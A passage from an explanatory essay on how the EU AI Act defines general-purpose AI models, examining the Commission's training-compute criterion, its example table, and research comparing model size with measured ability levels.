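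But these areas come from a list of 14 abilities that leaves out memory, planning, vision and social understanding, among others. GPT-5's worst result in the CHC-based test was in long-term memory, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents were good at engineering but bad at judging which ideas to pursue. If a model reads a lease well, it will probably also do well at a logic question about the lease, but this is much weaker evidence that it can manage the tenancy. Predictions based on ability profiles can help, but testing the model on the job itself is safest.

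How closely people should supervise a system depends on its autonomy as well as its breadth. An assistant that only answers questions needs different oversight from one that sends payments on its own, even if both can discuss the same subjects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that rules ignoring degrees of autonomy could create unnecessary barriers for some agents and leave dangerous gaps in the oversight of others.

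### How EU law draws the line

The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, makes generality a legal category. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many products. Companies that put such a model on the EU market must document it, publish a summary of its training data, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Some open-source models don't have to meet all of these requirements.

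The Act doesn't say how much generality is significant, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't define it either. The Commission instead provides an indicative criterion with two parts:

- developers used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, to train the model;
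- the model can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

The criterion isn't conclusive, as the Commission's examples show. A model that meets it isn't general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that falls short can still qualify if it is general enough.

| What developers trained the model on or for | Training compute | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
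|---|---|---|---|
| A broad range of text from the internet | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Probably |
| Text, but it can't do a wide range of tasks | 10²² FLOP | No | No |
| Transcribing speech | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
| Making music with sung lyrics | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
| Playing chess or video games | 10²⁴ FLOP | No, because of its output | No |
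| Modelling the weather | 10²⁴ FLOP | No, because of its output | No |

Five of the six models used the same amount of compute, but only one is probably general-purpose. The type of output rules out the chess and weather models, while classifying the transcription and music models requires looking at what they can do. The Commission says it emphasizes language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of capabilities. This fits the earlier explanation of why LLMs became broad.

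The Act has a separate systemic-risk category meant for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this category. EU law thus separates breadth from capability in principle, although it uses training compute to help identify both.

### Does the criterion track generality?

Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with a billion weights would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on slightly less text, but the model has 405 times as many weights, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 380 times the threshold.

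Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission's working paper had proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP. The Commission explains that it raised the figure to 10²³ because the models below that level in its examples came from universities and other non-commercial groups, and it didn't consider those models typical of the ones the Act should cover. That is a reasonable way to decide who should have to comply, but it doesn't measure generality, so it doesn't show that models become general at 10²³.

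Burden and colleagues offer a way to check how closely a model's size corresponds to its abilities. They use the ADeLe scales to average each model's ability levels in four areas. The table compares the models by number of weights because their compute estimates are uncertain. The Qwen models learned partly from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

| Model | Weights | Average ability level |
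|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 1.61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 11 billion | 2.63 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 90 billion | 3.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 3.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 3.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 4.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 4.40 |

Larger models do better within each family, but size is a poor guide to performance across families. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model performs almost as well as a Llama model with 58 times as many weights, and the 14-billion-weight version beats the Llama model. A regulator who looked only at the small model's own training would miss the work that went into DeepSeek-R1.

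Erben and colleagues describe the same problem more generally. They say the link between compute and capability has weakened because developers now train models on the output of other models and let them reason for longer after training. They would use compute thresholds mainly to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The EU's generality criterion covers far more models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in 2025 that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that level of compute and another 126 that might have reached it.

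Burden and colleagues propose testing models directly instead. Their procedure first excludes any system that can't take instructions for flexible tasks, which would rule out chess engines regardless of their compute. It then measures ability in the four areas and either averages the results or requires a minimum level in most of them. They leave the minimum to regulators.

That choice is difficult. The researchers suggest that an average of 4.0 would pick out the models that experts and users intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o averaged 3.90 in their results, so it would narrowly fail, as would Llama 3.1 405B. The average also measures capability more than breadth. It works as a rough measure of generality only because these models perform fairly evenly across the four areas.

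Compute has practical advantages over such tests. Developers can estimate it before they train a model, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model. A small company can more easily do one multiplication than run thousands of test questions. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities and says it may use benchmarks in the future.

The criterion is therefore an easy first filter for deciding which companies have to comply, and the type of output separates broad models from narrow ones better than compute does. Meeting it isn't evidence that a model is close to human generality. Under the Act's preamble, a model should count as having significant generality if it has at least a billion weights and its developers trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision, such as learning to predict the next piece of text. Llama 3.2 1B seems to fit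 that description, and its average ability level was 1.61.
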